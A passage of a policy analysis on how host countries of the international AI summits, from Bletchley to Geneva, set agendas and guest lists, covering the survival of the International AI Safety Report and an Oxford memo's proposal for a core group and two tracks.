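South Korea would have found it hard to drop safety from the agenda with Britain as co-host, and it may not have wanted to, since it was planning its own safety institute. But Britain didn't stop South Korea from widening the agenda or running a separate forum alongside the summit, and British influence faded afterwards. When the summit closed, Donelan said the UK would keep "the leading role on the global stage" in discussions of risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Britain wasn't a co-host in Paris, and France left thresholds out of its statement.

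India's influence as co-chair in Paris is harder to see. An Indian official co-chaired the working group on governance with Henri Verdier, but France chose the leaders of all five tracks. The Paris statement's emphasis on access suited India, though France had its own reasons for it. India's clearest gain was becoming the next host. A month before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues had suggested in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that India's role as co-chair could be a sign that it would host next.

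They also proposed that each summit be co-hosted by a country that has frontier AI companies and one that doesn't, because most of the world would never get a turn if only countries with such companies could host. Velasco and colleagues point out that this risks deadlock when the two hosts disagree.

### How the International AI Safety Report survived

The International AI Safety Report is the best example of work that later hosts couldn't stop. It reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, where governments resolved to support future editions. Full editions followed before Paris and New Delhi, with an update in October 2025, as the Atlantic Council noted.

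The host of the next summit has little control over what goes into the international AI safety report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. France and India could give safety less time at their summits, but they couldn't change the experts' findings.

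India's government praised the 2026 edition. In a statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities". He also highlighted the report's discussion of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But India left both safety and thresholds out of its declaration, and nothing obliged it to use the report's evidence there.

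Major powers can ignore the report too. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, which China and the EU supported.

In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released its own preliminary report. It covers seven fields, including the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). When it came out, Bengio warned that science can't yet guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. A host that ignored the older report would now get much the same warning from the UN. But governments may eventually ask why they need both reports, and the UN panel has the firmer mandate.

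### How one host hands over to the next

Switzerland had prepared its bid with India, and the order of hosts seems to have been clear well before Parmelin announced the Geneva summit in New Delhi. On 3 February 2026, Parmelin and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, discussed a summit "set to be hosted in Geneva in 2027 and the UAE in 2028", according to *UAE President President of the Swiss Confederation discuss strengthening bilateral relations* (2026) on the UAE President's website.

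This early coordination probably helped prevent a gap in the series or a contest between rival hosts that no rule could have settled, but it didn't oblige Switzerland to continue India's work. Ambassador Thomas Schneider told the New Delhi summit that Switzerland supported India's three principles and would build on the results of all four earlier summits, but had not yet chosen its own focus (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

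The Swiss priority of "prosperity and progress for all" would fit easily into India's programme, but the Swiss government hasn't announced that any of India's seven working groups will continue. In the New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, Switzerland and the other endorsers looked forward to "concrete actions for the three Sutras" but didn't agree that the next host would organise any.

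India has stayed involved in some way. After talks with Modi in New Delhi, Parmelin called India a key partner for the Geneva summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

### Why hosts need the United States, China and the companies

Dennis and colleagues warned that without the United States and China, the AI summit series could become "a largely empty exercise". Most of the leading AI companies are American. China doesn't regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to discuss global governance, but it considers itself a founding member of the summit series. The UN includes both countries, but Dennis and colleagues thought it poorly suited to working out detailed technical agreements between major powers.

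France worked hard to get China to attend. In May 2024 Macron and President Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration confirming China's participation, and Bouverot's team visited Beijing that November. Dennis and colleagues recommended making security a core agenda item to keep the incoming Trump administration interested. France had other priorities, and the United States refused to sign the statement.

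France depended on the major powers but still wrote a text that one of them disliked, and its dependence made that choice damaging.

Hosts depend on companies in a similar way. A host can leave out a company it finds difficult, but then it gets no promise from that company.

These restraints don't reliably protect the work of earlier summits, because hosts need American support, which pushes them towards whatever the current administration wants. In 2023 the American government was willing to endorse language on catastrophic harm, so a host that wanted its signature could include the subject. By 2026 the American government disliked talk of AI safety, so a host that wanted its signature had a reason to leave the subject out.

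### The case for leaving hosts free

Velasco and colleagues discussed how to change this system in a January 2025 memo, shortly before the Paris summit. Some of the memo's 30 authors had a stake in its recommendations. De Zoete had led Britain's work on Bletchley and co-led its negotiations for Seoul, Bengio chaired the safety report, and two others worked for Google DeepMind, which could gain a regular place at summits under the memo's plan. Not all 30 authors agreed with every recommendation.

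They acknowledged that discretion had served the first two summits well. A leader who can shape a summit around national priorities has a reason to spend time and political effort on it. Officials can use that attention to win promises from other governments and companies. One government can also decide faster than a committee. Britain held the first summit about five months after announcing it, which would have been difficult if it had first had to negotiate the theme and guest list.

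Discretion also lets a new host address what earlier hosts neglected. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) credits India with moving the discussion away from "a handful of elite capitals" towards a more geographically representative group. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva* treats the differences between hosts as a strength and encourages Switzerland to make a distinctive contribution.

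Leaders may not need this much freedom to take an interest. Velasco and colleagues concede that determined heads of government may explain the high-level engagement in the series, rather than flexible arrangements. Leaders also host G20 summits, even though they inherit the members and working groups. Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host a climate conference whose agenda neither could have set alone.

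### The case against

The main objection is that work stops when a new host doesn't care about it. Velasco and colleagues feared that topics would change from year to year and that hosts would neglect important projects outside their own priorities. They added that Britain and other early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts might lack.

Risk thresholds are the clearest example. France and India both signed the Seoul ministers' statement on them, then dropped the subject when they hosted their own summits.

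Contributors to the Swiss consultation also complained about summits that produce principles without putting them into practice, according to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, which recommended a "credible follow-up mechanism" for Geneva. A lack of links with other forums is a related problem. DFRLab criticized New Delhi's silence on the UN's new AI bodies and warned that separate initiatives could develop in isolation.

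Host control can also make the guest list look biased. Even if a host chooses fairly, a country left out has no published criteria to check and no one to appeal to. Velasco and colleagues list "perceived favouritism" among the risks of letting hosts choose.

### How the Oxford memo would divide the powers

Velasco and colleagues propose splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as today's most powerful ones. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest.

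| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance of advanced AI | Public benefits and wider effects on society |
| Participants | A core group of countries, plus leading AI companies | A broader set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by a steering committee |
| Who sets the agenda | The core group's committee | The host |
| Final say on deliverables | The host | The host |

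A committee drawn from the core group would keep a multi-year roadmap, and hosts would coordinate through a troika like the G20's. A small permanent team would keep records and help each host. The core group would choose hosts two years ahead from bids by its members, rotating the summit between regions where possible.

Under this plan, the core group could have put risk thresholds on its roadmap after Seoul. France would then have had to make room for them in Paris, where governments could have presented their proposals. But France would have had the final say on the summit's deliverables, so it could have held the discussion and left thresholds out of the statement. Velasco and colleagues recommend focusing any political declaration on Track 1, but they give the core group no way to insist on this.

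That concession probably makes the plan easier for hosts to accept. It also means the core group could guarantee a discussion of advanced AI but not a result.

Velasco and colleagues also considered other ways to set the agenda and choose participants, including keeping the current system.

| Power | Option | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Host-led, as now | Each host chooses the topics | Earlier work may lapse |
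| Agenda | Several workstreams | Businesses, civil society and others run parallel groups | Costly and hard to coordinate |
| Agenda | Coordinated succession | Three successive hosts write an 18-month programme | One powerful host may dominate |
| Agenda | Steering committee | An international group sets long-term priorities | Members may disagree, or special interests may take over |
| Participants | Host-driven, as now | The host decides, perhaps after consulting its predecessor and successor | Selection may look partial |
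| Participants | Curated membership | Countries qualify by meeting set criteria | Fair criteria are hard to agree on |
| Participants | Blended model | Permanent members attend alongside the host's guests | Members and guests may clash |
| Participants | Universal participation | Every country may attend | Decisions are harder and results may be weaker |

Velasco and colleagues' plan combines several of these options. Its 18-month programme already looks dated, because they wrote when summits took place every six to nine months. The Paris, New Delhi and Geneva summits will span 28 months, so a programme written at the start could be badly out of date by the end.

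### Who would choose the core group

Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing the core group by countries' AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers, their concentration of experts and their AI regulation. One of their tables also lists "FLOP?", a measure of computing work. These criteria could produce very different lists depending on how they are weighted.

They don't explain who would apply the criteria the first time. The group's members would choose the hosts and set the main agenda, so its founders would gain a lasting advantage. A host or a few like-minded governments would presumably have to pick those founders, which would repeat the problem the plan is meant to solve.

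Their provisional list has 16 members: the ten countries and the EU named in the Bletchley testing statement, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. It includes no Latin American or African country, not even Kenya, which belonged to the network of AI safety institutes. Because no African country could bid, rotation between regions would leave out Africa. Switzerland isn't on the list either, so it couldn't have bid to host the Geneva summit unless the group had admitted it first.

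Velasco and colleagues recognised that a small group might look exclusive. They answered that Track 2 would bring in other countries and that the UN already offers a forum open to everyone. But a country outside the core group could discuss the benefits of AI without having a say on the most dangerous systems, which could harm its people too.

Velasco and colleagues want leading AI companies in Track 1, perhaps as observers, because governments need their knowledge and cooperation. They don't reserve a similar place for civil society. Another objection, then, is that companies that governments might want to regulate would have regular access to the main discussions, while many of their critics would not.

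### What Paris and New Delhi show

The two summits held since January 2025 support the warning about unfinished work. Paris is a weak test of the warning about shifting themes, because France had already announced its five tracks when Velasco and colleagues were writing. New Delhi is a better test, and India gave advanced AI even less prominence there than France had in Paris.

Another of their worries, that political attention might fade as other AI forums multiplied, has not come true. Over 100 countries took part in each summit. About 20 national leaders went to New Delhi, according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). India also got the United States and China to endorse the same main declaration for the first time since Bletchley. Dennis and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the Oxford memo, had wanted the series to secure commitments from both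 powers. India got both endorsements without a core group, but the text says little about severe risks.

The shift away from safety doesn't prove that hosts have too much freedom, because the core group might not have prevented it. France, India and the United States would all have been members. Any of them might have blocked an item on risk thresholds if the group's committee had needed consensus, and the United States could have stayed away if the committee had decided by majority. Still, a government would have had to persuade the others to drop an item from an agreed roadmap, whereas France and India, as hosts, could leave it out on their own.

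Some changes of theme may also be a natural progression. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, a guest who had attended all four summits said Bletchley put AI on the global agenda and Seoul formally brought in the private sector. On this view, later hosts had good reason to do something different. But that doesn't justify governments abandoning a task they have set themselves.

Governments could deal with that problem more simply by agreeing that each host will set aside time for promises due by its summit and publish what became of them. UN climate conferences have a similar rule, under which unfinished items automatically go on the next agenda. Governments wouldn't need to choose a core group, and hosts would keep control of the name, the guests and the rest of the programme. Under this rule, France and India would have had to explain publicly why work on risk thresholds had stopped, though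 they could still have declined to support the thresholds.

### What Switzerland has adopted

Switzerland hasn't announced a core group, a steering committee or a roadmap beyond 2027. The Swiss Federal Council set the theme and priorities itself. The "Road to Geneva" events let outsiders contribute ideas but not vote on the agenda.

Geneva's two priorities look a little like the memo's two tracks, since one is about prosperity and the other includes safe use. But the Swiss government chose both and hasn't reserved either for a smaller group of countries.

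The arrangements between hosts are closer to the memo's proposals. The choice of the Emirates for 2028 was public about two years in advance. Switzerland is also working with both its predecessor and its successor, which resembles a troika. How much influence the Emirates will have is unclear. The Emirati state news agency called the Emirates a co-chair, but Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation* refers only to Switzerland's "interest in partnering" with the country.

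A partner might help draft the outcome document or do little more than attend planning meetings. There is no evidence that the Oxford memo led to any of these arrangements, and the governments could have made them for their own diplomatic reasons.

A core group of leading AI countries would be hard to reconcile with Parmelin's position. In New Delhi, he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers wouldn't control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Schneider promised that the Swiss would be "only" facilitators and would develop the summit's focus together with others. Six months later, the Federal Council announced the theme and priorities as its own decision.
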